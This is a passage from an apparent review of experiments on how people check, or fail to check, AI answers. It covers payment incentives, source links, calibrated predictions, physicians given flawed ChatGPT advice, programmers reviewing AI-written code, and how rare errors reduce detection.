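| AI, no pay | 2% | 11% | 87% |
| AI, pay | 8% | 16% | 76% |

Among people with AI, pay raised the share of "I don't know" answers from 2% to 8%, still far below the 41% among paid people without AI. Pay cut the share of wrong answers by 11 percentage points among people with AI and by 8 points among people without it. It hardly changed the harm from AI access, which raised the share of wrong answers by 47 points without pay and 44 points with pay.

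The figures for right answers give more support to the view that the cost of checking matters. Access to the AI lowered the share of right answers by 17 percentage points without pay and by 11 points with it. With pay, people also asked for advice on fewer of the six questions (4.53 instead of 5.27). The advice was no better, so they must have used more of their own judgment. In a further experiment, where the AI's answer appeared automatically, pay raised the share of right answers from 7% to 14%.

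Even so, at the rates in the table, people who were paid and had AI would lose an average of 36 cents over six questions, compared with 3 cents for people without AI. They would lose nothing if they answered "I don't know" every time.

Their confidence may explain why they did not. In an earlier experiment with the same payments, people with AI rated their confidence at 73.5 out of 100 on average, and people without it at 37.7. Someone with a 73.5% chance of being right would expect to gain 4.7 cents by answering. These participants responded sensibly to the reward, given their false belief about the AI. This favours the deference account, since a larger reward gives people no reason to decline a question if they think they have the right answer.

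Participants may have based this belief on their experience of better systems, since Marcoccia and colleagues found that several leading models often answered all but the hardest of these questions correctly. The payments were small, and the researchers did not record whether anyone looked for the answer elsewhere. Other kinds of reward may work better. Marcoccia and colleagues cite research from 2000 by Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, who found that people followed wrong automated recommendations less often when held accountable for their accuracy.

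### A search button beside the answer

Making a check take less time or effort can lead more people to try it without making it more likely to succeed. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors*, the review of experiments on invented AI answers, distinguishes between doubting an answer, trying to verify it, finding the error and relying on the answer. Most of the studies it covers measure only reliance, so they can't show whether people who accepted a wrong answer had tried to check it. Two recent experiments recorded which sources people opened.

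In the first study, *The Decision to Verify*, Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne (2026) asked 199 people six difficult multiple-choice questions, such as which South American country has the most plant species after Brazil. Each question appeared with a chatbot's answer, and three of the six answers were wrong. A button on the same page opened a Google search for the question, and people could also use other sources. A browser extension recorded the pages they visited.

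Most people either always checked or never did. Of the 199 people, 82 opened ordinary web pages for all six questions, 63 for none, and only 54 for some. Yet in written comments afterwards, 115 described checking under certain conditions. Some of them may have checked with other AI tools, but the records suggest that people are less selective than they think.

People were no more likely to check when the chatbot was wrong than when it was right. Trust in chatbots was the strongest predictor of checking, and people with more trust were less likely to consult another source. People were somewhat more likely to open web pages when they thought a question was hard for the chatbot, which is consistent with weighing the chance of an error. Knowledge of chatbots did not predict checking, but people who knew more were more accurate when the chatbot was wrong.

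The deference account predicts behaviour like that of the 63 people who never opened a web page, even though a check was one click away. But they also had little to gain. A right answer earned £0.10, so a check certain to correct a chatbot that is wrong half the time would be worth £0.05 on average, or about 14 seconds' pay at the study's hourly rate of £12.50. On that calculation, the 82 constant checkers are the ones who need explaining. The cost account can say that they cared more about being right, but then who checks depends on the person rather than on the cost of checking.

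The true share of people who never check may be higher, because Yazan and colleagues excluded anyone who agreed with the chatbot on every question and finished in under five minutes. Many others left when they learned they had to install the extension, and those who stayed may have been unusually willing to make an effort. Participants also rated their trust in chatbots after the task, so the task may have influenced the ratings.

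### Which second source helped

Opening more web pages was not associated with higher accuracy. People who tended to consult other AI sources, such as a second chatbot or an AI summary of search results, were more accurate overall. However, they were no more accurate on the questions where they used these sources more than usual. Their advantage may therefore come from differences between people rather than from consulting the sources, so the result only weakly supports advising people to consult them.

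The questions were also hard to check by web search. Yazan and colleagues chose questions on which online sources conflict, and used the most common misleading answer in the search results as the chatbot's wrong answer. For the question about plant species, the chatbot answered Venezuela instead of Colombia, and a Wikipedia page also ranks Venezuela higher. Someone who checked that page would have seen the wrong answer confirmed. The button made checking easier, but a check had little chance of finding the error.

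In the second experiment, Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (*Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, 2025) asked 308 people eight factual questions each and showed them a language model's answers, half of which were wrong. Some answers came with an explanation, some with three links to sources, and some with both. The sources were better than in the first experiment: they were real and mostly accurate. The table gives the share of answers that people agreed with, and d′, which measures how well they told right answers from wrong ones.

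| What people saw | Agreed with right answers | Agreed with wrong answers | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 67.2% | 78.2% | −0.33 |
| Answer and sources | 73.4% | 68.2% | 0.15 |
| Answer and explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% | −0.17 |
| Answer, explanation and sources | 79.9% | 76.9% | 0.10 |

The d′ values start below zero because the researchers chose questions that most people in a pilot test got wrong, so the wrong answers tended to look more plausible. An explanation made people agree more with both right and wrong answers. Sources without an explanation made people agree more with right answers and less with wrong ones, as the cost account predicts when checking gets easier.

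Most participants (189 of 308) never opened any of the sources, though, while 45 opened at least one every time they could. As in the chatbot experiment, people opened sources about equally often for right and wrong answers, roughly a quarter of the time. When they did, they spent about a minute longer on the question and received no extra pay for that time.

When the model was wrong, people who opened a source answered correctly 37.0% of the time, compared with 24.2% for people who had sources but opened none and 19.5% for people who had no sources. Sources raised accuracy on these questions by 7.9 points overall, to 27.4%, and nearly half of that gain came from cases where people didn't open one. This breakdown is rough because the people who opened sources were different from those who ignored them, but easier checking may not explain the whole improvement. People who opened a source still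 got 63% of these questions wrong.

Some wrong explanations contradicted themselves. One included the claim that more than two-thirds of South America's people live in Brazil, but also gave populations of about 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent, which makes Brazil's share roughly half. A reader could find this error without opening another source. People still agreed with 69.7% of the wrong answers whose explanations contained such contradictions, compared with 83.3% of those whose explanations were consistent.

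This is strong evidence that making a check almost effortless is not enough, although only three of the questions had contradictory explanations, and those questions may have differed in other ways. Kim and colleagues also found signs that checking depends on the setting. In an earlier study, 16 people thought aloud while using ChatGPT, and they opened sources at a rate of 63.8%, compared with 25.8% in the online experiment. They may have checked more because a researcher was watching.

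A general warning takes little effort to read, but it does not tell people which answers to check. The review of organisation-backed advisors describes a trial in which the message "ChatGPT can make mistakes" did not change how medical students used ChatGPT's diagnostic advice. In other work, describing where an AI system tends to fail did help people find its errors. The cost of checking can explain the difference, because a specific warning directs people to the few checks most likely to find an error, while a general one leaves them to check everything or nothing.

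The review also points to lawyers who have filed documents citing court cases that an AI system invented. A lawyer can usually look up a case with little effort, and courts have penalized lawyers who did not. By May 2026, a public database listed 1,434 legal cases involving invented material. These lawyers either thought an error very unlikely or did not consider the possibility. The count does not show how often lawyers fail to check, because nobody knows how many invented citations they caught before filing.

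### Less effort or mistaken beliefs?

In all of these experiments, a person who lets an error through may have made too little effort or given the AI too much weight. Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky tried to separate these two explanations in *Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (2025, revised August 2026). Online participants judged whether statements based on Wikipedia were true. With each statement, they could see the AI's estimate of the probability that it was true and a link to a Google search. They earned 35 cents for each right answer, and greater accuracy raised their chance of earning another $20. After each statement, they saw the right answer.

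The researchers explained to participants that the AI's estimates were calibrated, so participants knew roughly how likely each prediction was to be wrong. In the first stage, 1,501 people judged 30 statements each. They spent about 40% less time on a statement when the AI rated it certainly true than when the AI gave it a 50% probability. They also used outside sources less when the AI's confidence was high.

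This is the clearest support for the cost account, because people checked less where a check was less likely to find an error. If anything, they may have checked confident predictions too much. They spent about 60% as long on predictions near 100% confidence as on those at 50%, even though the former are almost never wrong and the latter are no better than a coin toss. Part of that time went on reading the statement and entering an answer.

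In the second stage, each person judged some statements with the AI's predictions and others without them. The predictions cut the average time from 48.3 to 44.6 seconds and the share of statements for which people used an outside source from 69.4% to 63.0%. Accuracy still rose, from 68.9% to 72.3%. Effort fell much less than in an experiment by Dell'Acqua (2022), cited by Agarwal and colleagues, where more precise AI predictions reduced it by nearly 40%.

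To separate the effects of effort and belief, Agarwal and colleagues first compared participants' performance with that of the AI alone. Participants did worse than the AI whenever it put the probability above 69% or below 33%. Reduced effort cannot explain this, because a person who does no checking can match the AI by adopting its answer. Participants must therefore have combined the AI's prediction badly with what they knew or had found out.

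To estimate how much these mistakes mattered, the researchers built a statistical model that combined each participant's stated probability with the AI's. It classified 75.3% of the statements correctly, compared with 73.3% for the participants. The gap of about two points equals 7.7% of the participants' errors. This is a minimum estimate of the mistakes' effect, because the participants may have had useful information that their stated probabilities did not capture.

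People could have made these mistakes by trusting the AI too little or themselves too much. To find out which, Agarwal and colleagues estimated how good people's own information was at each level of effort, using the statements people judged without AI predictions. They measured effort by the time taken, clicks on the search link and reported use of other sources. They assumed that the same effort produced equally good information when people could see the AI's prediction, and worked out how much weight people gave to their own information and to the prediction.

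People gave about the right weight to the AI's predictions but too much to their own information. When they were certain that a statement was false, it was true 29% of the time, and this overconfidence was worst among those who had not used an outside source. Putting in less effort made their own information only slightly less accurate. The earlier study by Agarwal, Moehring and others concluded instead that radiologists gave the AI too little weight.

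The separation is valid only if the three measures of effort capture everything that matters, and they cannot record how hard someone was concentrating. Agarwal and colleagues also did not preregister this part of the analysis. But the main result is evidence against the deference account, because participants lost accuracy by overruling confident predictions that were usually right. The film experiments had the opposite result, perhaps because people saw a fluent answer with no reliable indication of how likely it was to be wrong. Participants in Agarwal and colleagues' study checked some predictions more than others, and they had good reason to, because they saw a calibrated probability for every statement and got feedback after every answer.

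The predictions came from GPT-4o, a leading model in 2024. Agarwal and colleagues estimate that with GPT-5.6 Sol, a leading model of mid-2026, even the best way of dividing the work between people and AI would improve accuracy only negligibly over the AI alone. With that model, few checks on this task would be worth a person's time, even if a right answer earned them 35 cents.

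## Do the laboratory findings hold in professional work?

Most of the people who ignored a search button or responded weakly to a bonus were online participants answering short questions for small payments. Professionals who use AI at work face different conditions, and four of the differences could make the experimental results misleading.

| In a typical experiment | In a typical job | How the experiment may mislead |
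|---|---|---|
| People lose little or nothing by being wrong | A mistake can cost a client, a licence or a patient's health | People make less effort, so too many errors get through |
| The AI is often wrong in 20% to 50% of cases | Errors are usually much rarer | People are warier, so too small a share of the errors gets through, though the total number is too high |
| A countdown lasts seconds or minutes | A heavy workload lasts all day | It could exaggerate or understate the harm |
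| There is one short answer to check | There is a long document or a program to check | Checking is easier, so too few errors get through |

Whether experiments overstate or understate the harm is least clear for time pressure. Experiments like the ten-second pathology test may overstate it because a doctor facing a countdown can't set a hard case aside or ask a colleague, as she often can at work. But they may also understate it because a countdown doesn't make people tired, as work can. *Explanatory Engagement Under Rare Anomalous Failure* (2026) summarises research showing that people who watch for a rare signal detect it less often the longer they watch. Ziadeh and Knoche (2025), in *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks*, cite work suggesting that tired people who search images or text may look only at what the AI has highlighted.

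### Familiar tasks and real stakes

If low stakes explain much of the over-reliance in experiments, professionals doing tasks from their own work should show less of it. Ziadeh and Knoche found some support for this in studies of explainable AI, which gives reasons or evidence for its output. They counted nine studies that found automation bias and four that did not, then looked at who took part.

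| Participants and task | Studies that found automation bias | Studies that did not |
|---|---|---|
| Online workers, on tasks in which they had no stake or knowledge | 5 | 0 |
| People with relevant training, on tasks unlike their own work | 2 | 0 |
| Professionals, on tasks from their own work | 3, with much weaker evidence | 4 |

The counts are approximate. The middle column adds up to ten instead of nine, and the list of nine includes one study twice.

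Ziadeh and Knoche suggest that many participants had no incentive to review the AI's recommendations properly. That is plausible, but they inferred it by comparing studies that also differed in other ways. Professionals know more about their own tasks, so their knowledge could also explain the pattern. Most of the studies that found automation bias also asked people to make predictions, such as whether an offender would commit another crime, which is harder than judging something that has already happened. Only 12 of the 41 papers in the survey tested a system with the professionals it was meant for.

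The radiologists in the aneurysm experiment and the Greek teachers were doing the kind of work they do every day, and many still let errors through. But none of them was responsible for an actual patient or pupil at the time, so these experiments can't show how much more careful they would be when the stakes are real.

### Doctors with training in AI

In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, Qazi and colleagues report a randomised trial conducted in Pakistan in the summer of 2025. All 44 physicians had completed a 20-hour course on AI that included how to evaluate its output critically. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six fictional patients and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT (running GPT-4o). Half of the physicians received its recommendations unchanged, while the other half received recommendations with deliberate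 errors in three of the six cases.

Three physicians scored the diagnostic reasoning without knowing which group each answer came from. The average score was 84.9% with error-free recommendations and 73.3% with flawed ones. After adjustment, the difference was 14.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). Participants' leading diagnoses were correct in 90.5% of cases with error-free recommendations and 76.1% with flawed ones, a difference of 18.3 points after adjustment.

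These averages understate the loss on the cases that contained an error, because only three of the six did. If the two groups did equally well on the other three, the loss on the flawed cases was about 28 points for reasoning and 37 for the leading diagnosis. According to NEJM Clinician, only about 70% of participants consulted ChatGPT, so the loss among those who did was probably larger.

Both groups had ChatGPT, however, so the difference combines the harm from wrong advice with the lack of help from correct advice. The trial can't show whether the physicians with flawed recommendations did worse than they would have without it. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of AI in medical education, describes a study that did make this comparison, using a simulated diagnostic task with 223 healthcare professionals. Wrong AI advice reduced accuracy to significantly below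 the level without AI.

Every physician in the Pakistani trial took the 20-hour course, and it did not prevent the harm. Without an untrained group to compare them with, the results can't show whether the course reduced it. Qazi and colleagues report their main results for all the physicians together, and 22 people in each group would be too few for a reliable comparison by experience.

*The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, an article from Columbia University's biomedical informatics department, describes a study that compared people with different amounts of medical experience. Explanations from a language model raised lay people's diagnostic accuracy by about 13% when the AI was right and lowered it by about 21% when it was wrong. Physicians' accuracy held steady even when bad advice came with a convincing explanation, and resistance to bad advice rose with clinical experience.

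This result and the Pakistani trial's could both be right, although they seem to conflict. If good advice from ChatGPT improves physicians' diagnoses, those who receive bad advice will do worse than those who receive good advice, even if they do no worse than they would have alone. The tasks also differed. A physician has more chances to repeat an error when listing possible diagnoses, the evidence for and against them, and the next tests to order than when only naming a disease.

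### Teams checking published research

Brodeur, Valenta and colleagues (2026) ran one of the experiments closest to professional work, reported in *AI-Assisted Teams Outperform AI-Led Teams but Not Human-Only Teams*. They randomly assigned 288 researchers, from master's students to professors, to 103 teams. Each team received a published social science article with its data and code, and had seven hours to reproduce some of the results, look for errors in the code or data, and suggest further tests of the findings.

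Some teams worked without AI, some used ChatGPT as they liked, and some were AI-led. People in the AI-led teams passed everything through ChatGPT and were not allowed to read the article or code themselves. An error counted as major if it could affect the article's claims, for example by changing one of the main variables.

| | Teams | Reproduced the results | Major errors found per team | Minor errors found per team |
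|---|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 33 | 94% | 1.70 | 1.00 |
| AI-assisted | 35 | 91% | 0.74 | 1.40 |
| AI-led | 35 | 37% | 0.23 | 0.69 |

The AI-assisted teams found less than half as many major errors as the teams without AI (p = 0.006). They found slightly more minor errors, but that difference could easily be due to chance. They were no more likely than the other teams to report errors that did not exist.

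The errors in this study were in published research and did not come from ChatGPT, so the result is about errors of omission, in which teams with an assistant overlooked serious problems that teams without one found. Brodeur and colleagues suggest that some teams may have shifted part of the responsibility to the AI. The assisted teams may also have spent time writing prompts that the others spent reading code. The advantage of working without AI was uneven. Teams without AI that used Stata, a statistics program, found the most major errors of any group.

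The exploratory results on expertise concern familiarity with AI, not skill at checking code. AI-assisted teams with more AI experience found errors sooner, although the differences were not statistically significant (p = 0.07). They also appeared to be faster and to find more minor errors than the teams without AI. There were too few teams in each group to be confident about any of these results.

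The article and the code were real, but the stakes were low. Every participant could become a co-author of the paper whatever their team found, and nobody earned more for finding more errors. The teams used GPT-4 and GPT-4o in 2024. Current models are much better at reading code and would probably find more of the errors themselves, but people also have more reason to leave the search to a better assistant.

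### Why a long output costs more to check

The code behind a research article may have hundreds of lines, any of which could be wrong. Suppose an AI writes a report with 50 factual claims, and each claim has a 1% chance of being wrong and takes 2 minutes to check. The report has a 39% chance of containing at least one error (1 − 0.99⁵⁰), and checking every claim takes 100 minutes.

A check is worthwhile only if it saves more time than it takes. Suppose 1% of claims are wrong, a check finds 80% of errors, and a missed error wastes 100 minutes. Checking one claim then saves an average of 0.01 × 0.8 × 100 = 0.8 minutes, which is less than half the time the check takes. A reader who weighs these times correctly and can't tell which claims are risky will check none of them, and about two reports in five will go out with a mistake.

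People can run code to check it, but this reveals only the errors that the chosen test triggers. Two functions that work separately may also fail together, and ten functions form 45 pairs. Omissions from a document or program are even harder to find because there is no line to check.

*On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) describes how scientists assessed AI-written reviews of research papers. One said they did not regularly read the code behind a paper because it would take too much time. Another thought an AI reviewer's criticism was correct but couldn't be certain without reading all of the code. A third checked several of the AI's claims with Claude Code, an AI programming tool. Checking this way takes much less effort, but the tool may make some of the same mistakes as the AI reviewer, in which case its agreement is weaker evidence than it seems.

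*How Do Software Professionals Evaluate AI-Generated Code?* (2026) cites research showing that developers tend to avoid the work of understanding code when their priority is to finish a task. Evaluating AI-generated code carefully can also use up the time that the AI saved.

### Programmers reviewing AI-written code

One proposed remedy is to have programmers review a short assertion instead of the whole program. An assertion is a line that states what must be true of a program's result and raises an error if it is not. In *Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions*, Kaufman, Murali and colleagues (2026) tested this by asking 86 Python programmers to judge ten AI-written assertions each, about half of which were wrong.

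The programmers recognised 74% of the correct assertions but only 49% of the incorrect ones, so they approved about half of the mistakes. Their d′ was about 0.62, somewhat better than the tutors' 0.41 but still low. Their confidence was about 4 out of 5 whether the assertion was right or wrong. Written explanations did not help overall, and poor ones left the programmers more confident than no explanation did. The experiment had no human-written assertions for comparison, so it doesn't show that programmers are worse at judging mistakes in AI-written assertions than in human-written ones.

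An example from the paper shows why even a one-line assertion can be hard to check. A program has to report whether any two numbers in a list are closer together than a given limit. The AI's assertion compares only numbers with different values, so it ignores two identical numbers, which are as close as numbers can be. A correct program would fail this assertion on a list such as 5, 5. In a follow-up study, ten programmers who thought aloud often compared each part of an assertion with the written description of the program, a method that can easily miss a mistake like this.

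Shorter outputs therefore don't always make checking easy, and it is uncertain how much experience helps. *From Preventive to Reactive* (2026) compared professional software engineers who had learned their trade before AI tools, adopted them in mid-career, or always used them. An engineer's group did not reliably predict how secure their work was. This is only a rough test of expertise, because it compares career histories instead of measured skill. *Do Comments and Expertise Still Matter?* (2025) examined how expertise affects the use of AI-written JavaScript, but all the code in the experiment was correct, so the study can't show whether experts reject more mistakes.

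Mousavi, Islam and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding the Impact of AI Code Assistants on Security API Usage*, asked 44 professional developers to write two pieces of security code, one with the AI assistant GitHub Copilot and one without AI. Copilot helped them write working code but did not make the code significantly more secure. The developers knew that the researchers would assess security, yet only two mentioned it in their prompts, and many did not realise that their finished code was insecure. Someone who saw only the Copilot code might blame the assistant for weaknesses that developers also leave in without it.

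### Does more review time catch more defects?

Spending longer on a review should help if people use the time to look for errors. In *Same Scrutiny, More Time*, Khojah, de Oliveira Neto and colleagues (2026) tracked the eye movements of 32 software practitioners as they reviewed code. People had written all of the code, but the researchers labelled some parts as AI-generated. Participants looked at the labelled parts for longer, by up to 60% for more complex code, but their eyes did not move in the smaller steps that would have suggested closer reading.

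Khojah and colleagues planted faults in the code but did not count how many of them participants found, so they can't say whether the extra time helped. They cite an earlier eye-tracking study in which people who looked longer at faulty code found more of the faults. That doesn't prove that looking longer helped them find faults, since people naturally keep looking at something odd once they notice it.

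An AI review can also change where people spend their time. In *Deep Learning-based Code Reviews* (Tufano, Martin-Lopez and colleagues, 2024), 29 developers reviewed programs with planted problems. Some started from a ChatGPT review, and others from an ideal review that pointed out every planted problem. Both groups concentrated on the places the review mentioned. Those with the ChatGPT review found more minor problems than developers working alone, but did not find a greater number of serious ones. Even the ideal review saved no time, because developers still had to understand each comment and check it against the code. As in Brodeur and colleagues' study, AI help did more for minor errors than for major ones, though the ChatGPT review did not reduce the number of serious problems developers found.

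Workplace evidence suggests that professionals check AI output when they feel responsible for it. *AI-Assisted Fixes to Code Review Comments at Scale* (2025) reports randomised trials in which engineers reviewing colleagues' code also saw AI-written fixes. Total review time rose by 3.0%, which was not statistically significant (p = 0.095), and engineers said they felt they had to vet the fixes before approving the code. When the researchers hid the fixes until reviewers chose to open them, review time did not increase. The trials measured review time, so they do not show whether reviewers also let more faulty fixes through when the fixes were hidden.

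In many software teams, a second person reviews code before anyone uses it, whereas most experiments end with one person's answer. *Novice Developers Produce Larger Review Overhead for Project Maintainers while Vibe Coding* (2026) looked at shared software projects where people wrote code largely by instructing an AI. Changes from less experienced contributors took longer to resolve and gave reviewers more work. An AI error that a novice misses may therefore take up a colleague's time instead of reaching the finished product. The study measured experience by the number of past contributions, which doesn't separate skill from activity.

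### What workers say about their own checking

Office work is harder to study this way because a memo or a market analysis often has no single right answer, so researchers have asked workers about it. In *The Impact of Generative AI on Critical Thinking* (2025), Lee, Sarkar and colleagues surveyed 319 knowledge workers, who described 936 occasions when they had used generative AI at work. People who were more confident in the AI reported less critical thinking, and people who were more confident in their own ability reported more. Respondents also described their work shifting from producing material to verifying and integrating the AI's output.

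These answers fit both the deference account and the rule for when to check, which would also lead people who trust an AI to check it less. But the answers can't show how many errors got through, because workers can't report mistakes they never noticed, and the least careful may have the fewest to report. People who describe both their trust in a tool and their own effort may also adjust one answer to fit the other.

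Self-reports also call for caution because they can differ from recorded behaviour. In Yazan and colleagues' experiment, far more people said they checked selectively than did so according to their browsing records. Yu, Cheng and colleagues found that people overestimated how much time AI saved them.

*Why Johnny Can't Vibe* (2026), a survey of 116 software developers, has the same weakness, although it asked directly about errors. Only 25% said they thoroughly read every line of AI-written code before running it, and 99.1% said they had accepted code that later turned out to contain a subtle bug. Those who read more carefully reported accepting such code less often (a correlation of −0.53). Careful reading may well have helped them catch bugs, but they may also have been better programmers.

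### Rare errors

Most experiments plant errors far more often than a good system makes them at work. In the mammography study, 12 of 40 suggestions were wrong. Such frequent errors probably make people more suspicious. In *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty* (Anthis, Cha and colleagues, 2026), 577 people watched an AI tool draw ten diagrams, of which it got one, three or five wrong. They then bid for the chance to use the tool themselves, with a reward of 50 cents if it succeeded. The average bid was 27 cents after one error, 24 cents after three and 21 cents after five.

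If the tool kept failing at the same rate, the chance to use it was worth 45 cents at the lowest error rate, 35 at the middle one and 25 at the highest. That is a drop of 20 cents, while the bids fell by only 6. The estimates of the tool's worth are approximate because success also depended on the participant's instructions to it. Still, the result suggests that people rely less on an AI system when it makes frequent errors, but don't cut their reliance as much as the errors justify.

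Rare errors may also be harder to notice. *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (2026), a study of people who classify images of blood cells, describes the prevalence effect, in which people answer "normal" more often and miss a larger share of abnormal cells when those cells are rare. Researchers have found the same effect in other visual searches. Complacency may add to it, because people also monitor a machine less closely when it rarely fails.

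People can miss a larger share of errors when errors are rare, even if their skill and attention stay the same. Suppose a reviewer's d′, a measure of how well she can tell wrong outputs from right ones, is 2, and she rejects any output that seems suspicious enough. If half of the outputs are wrong, she makes the fewest mistakes by setting her threshold so that she catches 84% of the errors and wrongly rejects 16% of the right outputs. The table shows what happens if only 50 of 1,000 outputs are wrong.

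| Threshold | Errors missed | Right outputs rejected | Total mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best when half of the outputs are wrong | 8 of 50 | 151 of 950 | 159 |
| Best when 5% of the outputs are wrong | 34 of 50 | 6 of 950 | 40 |

Raising her threshold cuts her total mistakes from 159 to 40, but she lets through 34 errors instead of 8. She would catch 84% of errors in an experiment where half of the advice was wrong, but 32% at work. She should lower the threshold if a missed error does more damage than a false alarm, as it often does in medicine.

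A second reviewer may help less than hoped. *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* points out that people who all see few abnormal cases may make the same mistakes, and combining their answers does not cancel out shared mistakes.

Researchers use frequent errors because studying rare ones takes much longer. They need roughly 96 errors to estimate, within about 10 percentage points, the share that people let through. If 30% of outputs are wrong, participants have to judge 320 outputs, which takes about 27 hours at 5 minutes each. If 1% are wrong, they have to judge 9,600, which takes 800 hours. Comparing experts with novices would take at least twice as long.

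Studying real work instead is also difficult, because someone has to find the errors that everyone missed. Employers could plant known errors in ordinary work and remove them before they did harm. They would have to plant very few, though, because reviewers who came across them often would start to expect errors and change how they work.
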